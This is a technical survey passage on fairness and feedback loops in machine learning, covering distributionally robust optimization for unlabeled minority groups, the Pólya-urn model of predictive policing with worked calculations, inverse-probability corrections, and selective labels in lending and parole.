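Bounding a group's risk today does not by itself keep the group in the data. If its share falls below the one assumed in setting the radius, the guarantee lapses. Proposition 4 of Hashimoto and colleagues gives a condition that prevents this under their retention model. Suppose every group has more than a share a_min of both users and newcomers, every group's retention is below some maximum ν_max, and the total number of users is at most the newcomers per round divided by 1 − ν_max. A group's share then stays above a_min in the next round if

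risk of the group ≤ ν⁻¹(1 − (1 − ν_max) × (its share of newcomers) / a_min),

where ν⁻¹ converts a retention rate back into the risk that produces it. Because the robust loss is an upper bound on every group's risk, a company that keeps the robust loss below this level in each round controls the risk of all groups in all rounds.

Suppose that a_min is 20%, that a group supplies half of the newcomers, and that the share of users who quit equals the error rate. If no group keeps more than 90% of its users, this group's error rate has to be at most 25%. If the best-served group keeps up to 99%, the limit drops to 2.5%, so when service improves for the majority, it has to improve for everyone else too.

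Hashimoto and colleagues say that this condition is hard to verify in practice. To check it, a company would need to know how users respond to errors and how many new users come from each group, and it would be unlikely to know the second without group labels. There may also be no model that meets the condition. In the example with users at −1 and +1, no model brings both groups' losses below 1.

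Still, DRO can remove the instability. In the previous section's example with two equal groups, squared distance and retention of exp(−loss), average-loss training multiplied a small gap in group size by about 1.10 each round. A DRO model whose ball contains both groups stays at 0, midway between them, whatever the mix. Both groups then lose users at the same rate, and the gap shrinks to 37% of its size each round. But the service stays small. If each group gains 1,000 newcomers per round, it levels off at about 3,160 users, whereas a service that abandons one group adds about 1,000 loyal users every round, so a company that cares only about its total number of users would prefer the runaway feedback.

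Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on the two simulated clusters described earlier. They set the threshold to 0.95, the best value for protecting a 20% group, and repeated the simulation ten times. With DRO, accuracy for the worse-served cluster held at about 80%, whereas with average-loss training it usually collapsed after about 300 rounds. In a separate test with unequal groups, the smaller group still had about 75% accuracy when it made up 1% of the data. For the three groups at the corners of a triangle, DRO makes the equal split the only stable state, the reverse of what average-loss training does. DRO did well on the two clusters partly because a single boundary can serve both of them well. The experiment with online workers also favored DRO.

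### When a loss is simply right or wrong

The bound can be true and still say nothing. Suppose each prediction is either right or wrong, and a share p of them is wrong. The worst weighting in the ball moves as much weight as it can to the wrong ones, so the robust error rate is

p + √(r × p × (1 − p)), or 100% if this is larger.

With an overall error rate of 10% and r = 9, this gives 0.1 + √0.81, or 100%. No formula could give a tighter bound, because all the errors might fall on the same 10% of people, and data without group labels cannot rule that out. With the squared radius of 81, the bound reaches 100% once the overall error rate exceeds 1.2%.

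In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove that when the loss records only whether each prediction is right or wrong, the model with the lower average error also has the lower robust error. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and average-loss training therefore choose the same model. This holds as long as the robust error is below 100%. In practice, engineers train classifiers on a graded substitute for the error rate. Hu and colleagues show that DRO then amounts to average-loss training with a steeper substitute, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers but does not in general protect it against a change in the population.

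Hashimoto and colleagues cite this work and accept that the bound can be loose, but reply that it is tight when losses vary much more between groups than within them. For example, the speech recognizer from the first section had an error rate of 5% for the majority and 15% for a 10% minority, or 6% overall. If the company treats each word as a separate right-or-wrong outcome, the robust error with r = 9 is 77%. If it first averages each user's errors over many sentences, and users within a group are alike, the robust error is 15%, the same as the minority's rate. DRO could therefore be much more useful to a service that can link sentences to accounts than to one that cannot. Hu and colleagues' own remedy is to add assumptions about how the population can shift.

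### Outliers and mislabeled data

A person with a wrong label has a high loss, and so does a member of a badly served group. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the problem occurs on real data. The researchers used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training cases. DRO was less accurate than average-loss training, and its accuracy fluctuated from one pass over the data to the next. The researchers then trained a model on average loss and removed the 200 cases with the highest loss, doing this five times in total. On the remaining 4,049 cases, DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels, DRO deteriorated sharply, while average-loss training hardly changed.

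Their remedy, also called DORO, sets aside the small fraction of the data with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. They tried it with the chi-square ball and with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst-off share of the data. With 5% errors and a 10% group, CVaR gives a bound of 50%, which is tighter than the 70% for the chi-square ball with r = 9. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group was 54% with average-loss training, 66% with CVaR and 72% with CVaR after trimming. But plain CVaR lowered average accuracy from 95% to 83%. On COMPAS, the differences for the worst-served group were within two percentage points.

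These gains warrant caution because Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the final models, and they found no satisfactory way to choose without them. Trimming can also remove the people DRO is meant to protect. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, and some runs trimmed 1%.

DORO's training procedure also has no guarantee of convergence and can fail at a task as simple as estimating a mean from contaminated data, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025). *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) applies a modified form of trimming to models trained across several data holders. In a test on US income data, the method improved accuracy for a racial minority without lowering overall accuracy.

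Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extend trimming to models that predict the time until an event such as death. They score a model by the share of patient pairs it puts in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In a simulation with a 90% group, an 8% group and 2% outliers, a standard model scored about 0.55 for the worse-served group. Setting aside 5% of the data before reweighting raised this to about 0.70, while the score for DRO without trimming swung widely during training. On breast cancer records with artificial outliers, linear models scored 0.50 for the worst group with standard training, 0.57 with an earlier form of DRO and 0.61 with the new method. On a second medical dataset, the score rose only from 0.618 to 0.631, less than the typical variation between runs, and the predicted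 survival probabilities became less accurate.

Kim and colleagues tuned their method without group labels, using the highest losses in the validation data. That makes their test closer to real use than DORO's. But they knew roughly how many outliers they had added, which a company would have to guess.

### Networks that fit every training example

DRO works only if some training losses are higher than others. A large neural network can fit every training example almost perfectly, including those from small groups, so all the losses are close to zero and reweighting them changes very little. The network can still fail on new members of the small groups.

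Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, demonstrated this with a version of DRO that uses known group labels, so missing labels do not explain the failure. When they trained networks on CelebA until they fit the data, accuracy for the worst-served group was 41% with both DRO and average-loss training. When they stopped training early, it was 88% with DRO and 25% with average-loss training. A strong penalty on large model weights had a similar effect. On a language task that asks whether one sentence contradicts another, early stopping raised DRO's accuracy for the worst-served group from 66% to 78%. Average accuracy was one to three points lower. In a third task, recognizing birds against misleading backgrounds, DRO helped even without these measures, though less.

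*Contextures* (2025), a later work by one of DORO's authors, concludes from such results that reweighting and DRO may not improve on average-loss training at all without strong regularization, early stopping or a different loss function. This problem should be smaller for a model trained on more data than it can memorize, because its training losses never all reach zero.

### Finding the groups from the data

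DRO protects any sufficiently large set of people with high losses, even if they have nothing else in common. Lahoti and colleagues' adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) protects only sets that a second model, the adversary, can identify from people's recorded traits and correct labels. Training alternates between adjusting the adversary's weights on people to raise the main model's loss and training the main model on the weighted data. A simple adversary can pick out a region of the data where the main model often makes errors, but not scattered mislabeled cases.

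Lahoti and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The table gives the AUC for the worst-served group, with DRO tuned for the best overall AUC.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
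| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

DRO did much worse than average-loss training on two of the three datasets, and ARL did slightly better than it on two. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to noisy labels and to groups that are hard to detect. A simple model could guess race from the other data with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. Some of that accuracy may reflect the size of the largest racial group. ARL does not solve the problem of bad labels either. On Adult, both methods lost accuracy as the researchers flipped more labels. DRO was set to protect groups of at least 20%, and it fell behind ARL only after more than 20% of the labels were wrong.

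Other methods infer the groups explicitly, for example by clustering people or predicting a missing trait from recorded ones. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that the inferred groups may not match the real ones, which can make a fairness measure computed from them too high or too low. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) avoids the need for a match by learning the groups together with a separate classifier for each. It aims for each group to do at least as well with its own classifier as with one trained on everybody, and for no group to do better with another group's classifier. Using separate classifiers removes the conflict over a single model that drives the instability, but each classifier needs enough data of its own.

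None of these methods ensures that the people it protects belong to legally protected groups or groups that have suffered discrimination. Hashimoto and colleagues call DRO unsuitable for decisions on loans, criminality and admissions because the minority it protects may differ from historically mistreated demographic groups. But researchers have tested DRO and its successors mostly on such tasks, including COMPAS and law school admission. Poor results on these tasks are weaker evidence against using DRO in a speech recognizer or a keyboard.

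Protecting the worst-served group is also different from closing gaps between groups. Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with a method that reduces differences in error rates between groups. That method narrowed the differences, but on the Adult dataset its AUC for the worst-served group was 0.835, lower than with average-loss training.

### Data that respond to the model

A chi-square ball contains only reweightings of people who are still in the data, so DRO with this ball cannot protect a group that has already left. Several researchers have combined DRO with performative prediction, the theory of models that change their own data, for different purposes. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) guards against a wrong assumption about how people will respond to a model. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) measures distance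 by how far data points would have to move, which allows for cases unlike any observed so far. Its method is designed to find a stable model, one that is optimal for the data it produces, although another model might do better once people had responded to it.

In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) come closest to addressing repeated retraining with a minority group. They prove that retraining with distributionally robust optimization (DRO) converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the deployed model. This condition is stricter than the one for average-loss training when the worst-case distribution shifts more than the data do.

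They also ran 30 rounds on artificial data with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, in which no straight boundary serves both groups well. Average-loss training settled at about 90% accuracy for the majority and 54% for the minority. DRO settled at 69% to 74% for the majority and 66% to 67% for the minority, depending on how strongly people responded to the model, and its overall accuracy was 11 to 15 points lower. The simulated people changed their recorded traits to get a better prediction, but none of them left, so the simulation does not test whether DRO keeps a minority from leaving. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) also calls the assumptions behind the convergence proof unrealistic, in particular those about how smoothly the worst-case distribution changes with the model.

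## A model of police sent where crime was recorded before

Distributionally robust optimization can give more weight to people already in the data, but it cannot add crimes that no officer was there to record. A police department that sends patrols where it has recorded crime before will have few records from the districts it seldom visits, and so little reason to send patrols there. Ensign and colleagues model this loop as a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, and work out where the patrols end up.

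### From colored balls to patrols

An urn holds red and black balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color, which makes that color slightly more likely on the next draw.

In the policing version, each color is a district and each ball is a recorded crime. The color of the drawn ball determines which district the police visit that day, so a district with 60% of the records has a 60% chance of a visit. If the officer finds a crime there, a ball of that district's color goes into the urn. If not, the urn stays as it was. Ensign and colleagues make these assumptions:

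- There are two districts and one officer, who visits one district each day.
- The choice of district depends only on the counts of past records, and not on the season or anything else about the districts.
- Each district has a constant crime rate, which patrols do not change.
- The officer discovers crime at the district's true rate.
- At first, only *discovered incidents* count, meaning crimes recorded because police were present. A later version adds *reported incidents*, which are crimes recorded because a resident told the police.

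The assumption about true rates is favorable to the police, because it rules out the possibility that officers record more crime in one district than in another for the same conduct. Any distortion in the model therefore comes from the choice of where to send officers.

Kinsman and Wong (2023), in *Proactive Policing as Reinforcment Learning*, point out that the definition of predictive policing used in the urn model would also fit a commander who, without a computer, sends officers wherever past statistics are highest. They conclude that the results apply to proactive policing in general.

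### Two districts with the same crime rate

If the two districts have equal crime rates, patrols should be split evenly between them. In the urn, the split instead settles at a random value. District A's long-run share of patrols follows a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and here has the starting numbers of records in A and B as its two parameters.

| Starting records, A and B | Average long-run share of A | Typical deviation from that average |
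|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 29 points |
| 10 and 10 | 50% | 11 points |
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 5 points |
| 600 and 400 | 60% | 1.5 points |

If two identical districts start with one record each, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of them. If District A starts with 600 records and District B with 400, the split stays close to 60:40 forever. District A gets about 60% of the visits, and because visits to either district are equally productive, it also supplies about 60% of the new records. The new records therefore match the old split even if that split was wrong, and having more records at the start makes the split harder to change.

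This is persistence, not runaway feedback. On average, each round passes on exactly the gap it received.

### Ten percent against eleven

In the first section's example, police find crime on 10% of visits to the quieter district and 11% of visits to the busier one. By a theorem of Ensign and colleagues, the busier district eventually gets every patrol.

The reason is that the difference in crime enters the records more than once. If the officer visits both districts equally often, the busier one supplies 1.1 times as many new records, or 52.4% of them, which is its true share of crime. If the officer then follows those records, the busier district gets 1.1 times as many visits, each of which is 1.1 times as productive. It now supplies 1.21 times as many new records, or 54.8%. In general,

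ratio of new records = ratio of visits × ratio of crime rates.

As long as police visit both districts, the busier district's share of new records is higher than its share of old ones. Its share of all records stays constant only at 0% or 100%, and 0% is unstable because any share above it grows.

The starting records do not affect which district eventually gets all the patrols. Under the theorem, it is the busier district, even if past bias gave the quieter one 90% of the records. How soon this would happen is a separate question.

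### When residents report crimes too

Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, so reported incidents arrive from both districts every day. They act much like the newcomers in the model of users who leave, because they arrive regardless of the system's last decision.

Let λ_A and λ_B be the crime rates, and let x be district A's share of the records. Reported incidents have weight w and discovered incidents have weight 1 − w, and both occur at the true rates. On an average day, A gains (1 − w)·x·λ_A from discoveries and w·λ_A from reports, and B's gains have the same form. The split settles where A's share of the new records equals its share of the old ones, which gives the quadratic

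(1 − w)(λ_A − λ_B)·x² + [w(λ_A + λ_B) − (1 − w)(λ_A − λ_B)]·x − w·λ_A = 0.

The long-run split is the root between 0 and 1. (The solution that Ensign and colleagues print has a minus sign that picks this root only if B has the higher rate.)

Their example uses two districts of Oakland, with data from an earlier study of drug crime by Lum and Isaac. The daily rates are 3.69 and 2.82 crimes, so the first district's true share is 3.69/6.51, or 56.7%. If the two kinds of incident have equal weight, the equation becomes

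0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0,

and x is about 60%. Other weights give the following splits.

| Weight of reports | Weight of discoveries | Share of patrols to the busier district |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 56.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 65.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 77.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 96.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |

Giving reports any positive weight keeps the share below 100%, so strict runaway feedback requires records made only by patrols. The share still exceeds its true value as long as discoveries have any positive weight. Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports can weaken the feedback but not remove it, and they propose filtering discovered incidents to remove what remains. The distortion ranges from three percentage points with equal weights to 40 when reports have a weight of 0.01. Judging a real system by this model therefore requires knowing what fraction of its records came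 from patrols.

The table also assumes that residents of both districts report crime at the true rate. If residents of the quieter Oakland district instead reported only half of the crimes there, a department that used reports alone would send 72% of its patrols to the busier district, even without feedback.

### How long runaway feedback takes

The theorem about 10% and 11% describes the limit after infinitely many visits. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* has a more useful result for working out how fast the process moves toward that limit. Suppose that only the drawn color gains balls in an urn, and that the two colors gain them at different average rates. The count of one color then grows in proportion to a power of the other count, and the power is the ratio of the two rates. Ensign and colleagues do not make the calculations that follow.

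With rates of 11% and 10%, the power is 1.1. If each district starts with one record and we ignore luck, the busier district's count equals the quieter one's raised to the power 1.1, so the ratio of the two counts is the quieter one's count to the power 0.1. A 90:10 split needs a ratio of 9. The quieter district must then have 9¹⁰ records, about 3.5 billion, and the busier one about 31 billion. At roughly one crime per nine or ten visits, this takes around 320 billion visits. Luck in the first few draws can change this figure greatly. Starting with more records reduces the role of luck but makes the wait longer. With 100 records in each district at the start, the split needs about 3.5 trillion records in total.

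A biased start lasts just as long. If the districts have rates of 10% and 11% and the quieter one begins with 90% of the records, it keeps its lead until its own count has grown 3.5-billion-fold. Over any period that matters to a city, the split stays near where the old records put it, as it would if the rates were equal. The practical danger in this case is that the error persists, and the busier district's eventual dominance hardly matters.

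The busier district's share of patrols grows faster when crime rates differ more or when old records are discarded. In their Oakland simulation, Ensign and colleagues remove 1% of the balls each day and run the urn for 1,000 days. Suppose the two Oakland districts start with 325 records, divided equally. At about that total, a day's discoveries replace the records removed that day. Without reported incidents, and again ignoring luck, the busier district's share of patrols grows as follows.

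| Treatment of old records | Share after 1,000 days | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them | 65% | About 1,500 years |
| Remove 1% a day | 92% | About 870 days |

If the department keeps every record, each day's discoveries make up a smaller share of the archive, so the split changes more and more slowly. If it removes 1% of them each day, the archive stays at a few hundred records and a new discovery always has about the same influence.

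Ensign and colleagues report similar results without the removal of old records. The calculated shares move in the same direction, and both pass the true 56.7% within 1,000 days. Concentration becomes near-total in that time only if old records are removed or the starting records already heavily favor the busier district. Individual runs would vary widely around these figures.

Removing records also changes what happens when crime rates are equal. The Beta distribution arises because random swings shrink as the archive grows. If the archive stays the same size, the swings do not shrink, so one of two identical districts eventually loses all its records by chance. With about three discoveries per visit and 1% of records removed each day, this would take on the order of ten thousand days.

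Some real systems limit the age of their data. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) describes the forecasting formula of PredPol, a commercial program, which gives older crimes less weight and has a suggested data window of 365 days. The faster row of the table may therefore be more relevant to such programs, to the extent that their records come from patrols.

Reported incidents can also be slow to correct a bad start. If two districts have equal crime rates, any weight on reports eventually restores an even split. According to another result in the same survey, the remaining gap shrinks as a power of the amount of data. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the gap halves on average when the total weight of the records grows about 2.8-fold. If reports have a weight of 0.1, the total must grow about 45-fold to halve the gap.

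### What an extra patrol finds

In the urn model, a district's discoveries rise in proportion to its visits. Whether this is realistic depends on how police find crime. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) describes two extremes. In its *random* model, officers stop people without knowing who has committed a crime, so twice as many officers find twice as many crimes, as in the urn. In its *precision* model, each officer goes straight to an offender, so a district's discoveries equal its number of officers or its number of crimes, whichever is smaller.

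The precision model can remove the runaway feedback. Suppose one district has six crimes a day, another has four, and the police divide ten officers between them in proportion to past discoveries. If seven officers go to the first district, they find only six crimes, while the three in the second find one each. The first district then has 67% of new discoveries but 70% of the officers, so its share of officers falls over time to the correct 60%. A share that starts too low rises to the same level.

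With only two officers in the same model, every officer always finds a crime. Discoveries then match deployments exactly, however the officers are split, so the department learns nothing about where crime is more common. Runaway feedback therefore depends on extra patrols continuing to produce extra records. That seems more plausible for minor drug offenses, which police may find whenever they look, than for burglaries, which are limited in number.

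Officers may also record crime at different rates in different places, contrary to the assumption about true rates. The urn then converges to the district where a visit more often produces a record, even if the other district has more crime. Brantingham (2018), in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, argues that bias can either inflate or deflate crime records. He co-founded PredPol, so he has a stake in the question, but the argument does not depend on his data. Police who are biased against a suspect's group may record a more serious crime. If the victim belongs to that group, the same bias may lead them to downgrade the crime or discourage a report, and future patrols then go elsewhere. The same neighborhood could therefore get too many patrols for drugs and too few for burglary.

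### Crime that patrols prevent

Departments send patrols to high-crime areas largely to prevent crime, but in the urn model patrols have no effect on crime. *Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime* combines 60 tests of hot spots policing, which concentrates officers in small high-crime areas. Crime fell by an average of about 8% by one statistical measure and 16% by another, and the paper describes the measure that gives the lower figure as misleading.

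A reduction of this size can determine whether the loop runs away. Suppose that sending every patrol to a district cuts its crime rate by 16%, and that sending a fraction of them cuts it by that fraction of 16%. With all the patrols, the busier district's rate falls from 11% to 9.2%, below the 10% in the district with none. The busier district's share of patrols therefore settles at about 77%, where the two rates are equal. If the full effect is 8%, the busier district's rate falls only to 10.1%, and it still ends up with every patrol. The full effect must exceed 9% to prevent this. For the Oakland rates the threshold is 24%, so neither estimated effect is large enough to prevent runaway feedback there. These comparisons are rough, because the tests measured particular programs in small areas, not the withdrawal of all patrols from half a city.

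If crime also rises where police don't patrol, the place with the most crime may keep changing. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022) simulates several sites whose incident rates fall with attention and rise without it. An allocator that always chooses the site with the highest estimated risk lowers the rate there while the rates at all the other sites rise. A city like this would have a different problem from the one in the urn model, because patrols would keep moving to wherever crime had risen.

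The effect on records also depends on the type of crime. Jabri estimates that patrols sent by PredPol in one large US jurisdiction reduced serious property and violent crime. He finds suggestive evidence that they increased recorded traffic incidents, over which officers have more discretion. If so, sending patrols to an area would lower later forecasts for that area based on burglaries and raise those based on traffic stops.

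### More districts and ranked lists

When there are more than two districts and only discovered incidents count, the district with the highest rate still ends up with all the patrols. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024) covers urns with many colors and random additions, and this model is a simple case. If one district out of 100 has a rate of 11% and the rest have 10%, its fair share of patrols is 1.1% and its eventual share is 100%. By the power rule, the wait is even longer than before. Starting from equal counts, the other districts' records would have to grow about 10²⁰-fold before the highest-rate district had half of the total.

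The rule the department uses to turn records into patrols has a much larger practical effect. Suppose the chance of a visit is proportional to a district's records raised to a power p, so that p = 1 is the ordinary urn. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* shows that, for two equally productive districts, the split of patrols tends to 50:50 if p is below 1, while one district gets nearly all the patrols if p is above 1. The ordinary urn is on the borderline between these outcomes, which is why it is so sensitive to small differences in crime.

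When p is above 1, early leads tend to last. Oliveira (2018) proves in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that if the initial counts are also large, a district with more than half of the records will very probably never fall much below its starting share. A lead can also outweigh a lower crime rate. With p = 2, and ignoring random variation, the 10% district stays ahead of the 11% district if it starts with more than 1.1 times as many records.

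In the extreme case, every patrol goes to the district with the most recorded incidents. If one district has 51 discovered incidents and the other has 49, the first gets every visit from then on. The second never gains another record, even if its true crime rate is ten times as high. Bias in the past records therefore determines the outcome immediately and permanently.

Real deployments are closer to this rule than to a random draw. In the jurisdiction Jabri studied, PredPol divided each district into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and marked the 24 with the highest predicted risk for each shift. Brantingham suggests matching the number of marked sites to the available officers, with perhaps three to six sites for three patrol cars. A box in 25th place gets no directed patrol, although it may be almost as risky as the one above it. Reports from residents can still move it up the list, but the example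 with 51 and 49 records excludes such reports.

A cutoff can also create apparent hot spots. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, discuss an earlier simulation that sent police only to the ten top-ranked regions. After 48 days, clearer hot spots had formed, even in data where crime was random and uniform. Its creators blamed the predictive model, but Semsar and colleagues object that ten regions would have received all the police even if the model had ranked every region equally. When the simulation excluded feedback, no hot spots formed in the random data.

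### Whether patrols should match crime rates

In the urn model, patrols are distorted when they are not allocated to districts in proportion to crime. Elzayn and colleagues describe this proportionality as the urn analysis's implicit standard of fairness and propose a different one, under which a person who commits a crime should have the same chance of being caught in any district.

The two standards can conflict. Suppose two districts have equal populations and crime rates of 11% and 10%, and officers stop people at random. If patrols are proportional to crime, an offender in the higher-crime district is 10% more likely to be caught than one in the other, and an innocent resident is 10% more likely to be stopped. Equal chances would require dividing patrols by population, which here means an even split. If officers can identify offenders, equal chances require more officers where there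 is more crime.

A department that only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible should send every patrol to the busier district, provided that visits there stay as productive when their number grows. It would find 11 crimes per 100 visits, compared with about 10.5 under either an even or a proportional split. By that measure, the runaway urn ends in the best possible allocation, although the gain is about half a crime per 100 visits and the other district gets no patrols.

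## Correcting records for where the system chose to look

In the urn model of policing, every discovered crime adds one record, however likely the police were to be in that district. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some discoveries before they enter the records, including a larger share of those from districts where police go more often.

### Discarding records in proportion to patrols

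Under the rule, when an officer discovers a crime, someone draws a second ball from the urn, and the crime enters the records only if that ball has the other district's color. If a district holds 90% of the records, the rule discards 90% of its discoveries.

Let x be the chance that police go to district A on a given day, and let λ_A and λ_B be the crime rates. The chance that a day adds a record is

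for A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)

for B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x.

Both lines contain the factor x(1 − x), so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B however patrols are split. Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10% and police go to A on 900 days out of 1,000.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 10 |
| Share discarded | 90% | 10% |
| Records added | 9 | 9 |

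The new records correctly show equal crime in A and B, but the old ones remain in the archive. If the archive started with 90 records for A and 10 for B, A's share would fall to 60% after about 7,400 visits, ignoring random variation. Without the filter, A's share would stay at 90% on average.

### Counting each record by how likely it was

The filter in this example throws away 82 of 100 discoveries. A department could instead keep them all and count each as 1 divided by the chance that police would be there to make it. This is *inverse-probability weighting*, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson introduced for surveys in 1952. A discovery in A counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and one in B counts as 1/0.1, or 10. Each district then has an estimated 100 crimes, the number an officer would have found by visiting it on all 1,000 days. Ensign and colleagues describe their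 filter as a version of this method that discards records at random instead of weighting them.

The difference matters once there are more than two districts. Drawing a second ball and checking for a different color then fails, although Ensign and colleagues expect their solution to extend to that case. Suppose three districts have crime rates in the ratio 3:2:1, so they should get 50%, 33% and 17% of patrols. By the same algebra as above, the third district's share shrinks to zero, and the other two split the patrols 60:40. Weighting gives the right ratio for any number of districts, as does a filter that keeps each discovery with a probability inversely proportional to the chance of a visit.

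### Reports from residents

A resident's report does not depend on where the officer went, so Ensign and colleagues filter only discovered incidents. They also keep the usual weight w for a report from the district that police visited, while giving a report from the other district a weight of 1 to make up for incidents that police were not there to discover.

Either step alone would be enough. After filtering, discoveries and reports are both in the true ratio, so their sum is too. Without filtering, the visited district gains (1 − w) + w = 1 times its crime rate each day, and the unvisited district also gains 1 times its own rate. The paper combines the two steps, which slightly overcorrects. For the two Oakland districts in the previous section, with equal weights for reports and discoveries, the busier district would get about 55% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. These results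 again assume that residents report crime accurately.

### The test on PredPol

Ensign and colleagues also tried the filter on PredPol. The filter affects only the records that go into the program, so they did not have to change the program itself. On each simulated day, PredPol trained on the previous 180 days of Oakland incidents and predicted a crime rate for each of two districts. The simulation then sent police to one district at random, with probability proportional to its predicted rate, and generated crime at rates estimated from drug use. The filter kept each discovery with a probability equal to the other district's share of the predicted crime. The researchers ran the one-year simulation 300 times.

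When the researchers paired the district with the most recorded crime with the runner-up, its correct share was 56.7%. When they paired it with a randomly chosen district, its correct share was 61.0%. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at these values. With the filter, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct values. Including reported incidents did not solve the problem unless the researchers also applied their correction.

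The correction therefore works with a more complicated predictor than an urn, at least when officers discover crime at the true rate. However, the simulation chose the district by lottery, unlike actual deployments. A department that patrols the top boxes on a ranked list has a 100% probability of going to those boxes and a 0% probability of going to the others, so the filter would discard every discovery.

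### What the correction needs

To use the filter or the weights, a department has to know the actual chance that officers visit a district. If officers skip half of the planned visits to a district, they discover half as much crime there, and the corrected records show half its true crime rate.

Neither method corrects for what officers do once they arrive. If officers record the same conduct twice as often in A as in B, the corrected records settle at a 2:1 ratio even if crime is equal. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discoveries do not reflect true crime rates.

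Police also have to visit every district reasonably often. The following table shows what happens over 1,000 days in a district where daily visits would turn up 100 crimes.

| Chance of a visit each day | Expected discoveries | Weight of each | Typical error in the estimate of 100 | Chance of discovering nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 14 | Near zero |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 31 | Below 0.01% |
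| 1% | 1 | 100 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 316 | 90% |

The estimate is right on average in every row. But at 1%, it is 0 if officers discover no crimes, 100 if they discover one and 200 if they discover two, so it is nearly useless for planning patrols. The filter avoids large weights but loses just as much information. With a 99:1 split between two districts with equal crime, it keeps only about 2% of discoveries.

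If the department never sends anyone to the district, it makes no discoveries there whether the crime rate is 1% or 50%, so no weighting of the records can distinguish these cases. To distinguish them, the department has to send someone there or find another source of information.

### What accepted applicants cannot reveal

A lender that approves only applicants above a cutoff has no repayment records for the rest, just as a department has no records from districts it never visits. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted people can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. In their example, every applicant would repay a loan, but only 10% have a trait that the lender's model favors. The lender accepts only those people and they all repay, so retraining makes the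 model's preference for the trait as strong as possible.

Data on accepted people can also hide unfairness. Suppose 100 creditworthy people from each of two groups apply, and a lender approves 80 from one group and 40 from the other, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the lender examines only the people it approved, the approval rate is 100% in both groups and the gap disappears. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent both the accuracy and the fairness of credit algorithms.

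In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo simulate lenders that try to close such a gap. Three algorithms with fairness constraints, which could measure the gap only among accepted applicants, had true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, compared with 0.38 for an algorithm that ignored fairness. The researchers' method predicts the missing outcomes, uses inverse-probability weighting to train the predictor, and accepts more applicants whose outcomes are uncertain. It reduced the gap to 0.03, but the lender made less money. Starting with 1,000 units, the lender had about 1,250 with this method and about 1,630 with the others.

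### Exploration in parole and policing

Accepting uncertain applicants partly to learn about them is a form of *exploration*. *Decision making with limited feedback* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) studies how much exploration parole decisions would need. It compares parole to "apple tasting", a standard problem in learning theory in which a grower can find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. A parole board likewise finds out whether a prisoner will reoffend only by releasing them.

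The proposed algorithm releases everyone who a classifier predicts will not reoffend. It releases each of the others with a probability of roughly √(M/T), where M is the number of mistakes the classifier makes and T is the number of cases. With 25 mistakes in 10,000 cases, this probability is 5%. If M stays the same, the expected number of extra mistakes grows only with the square root of T, so the expected number per case falls towards zero.

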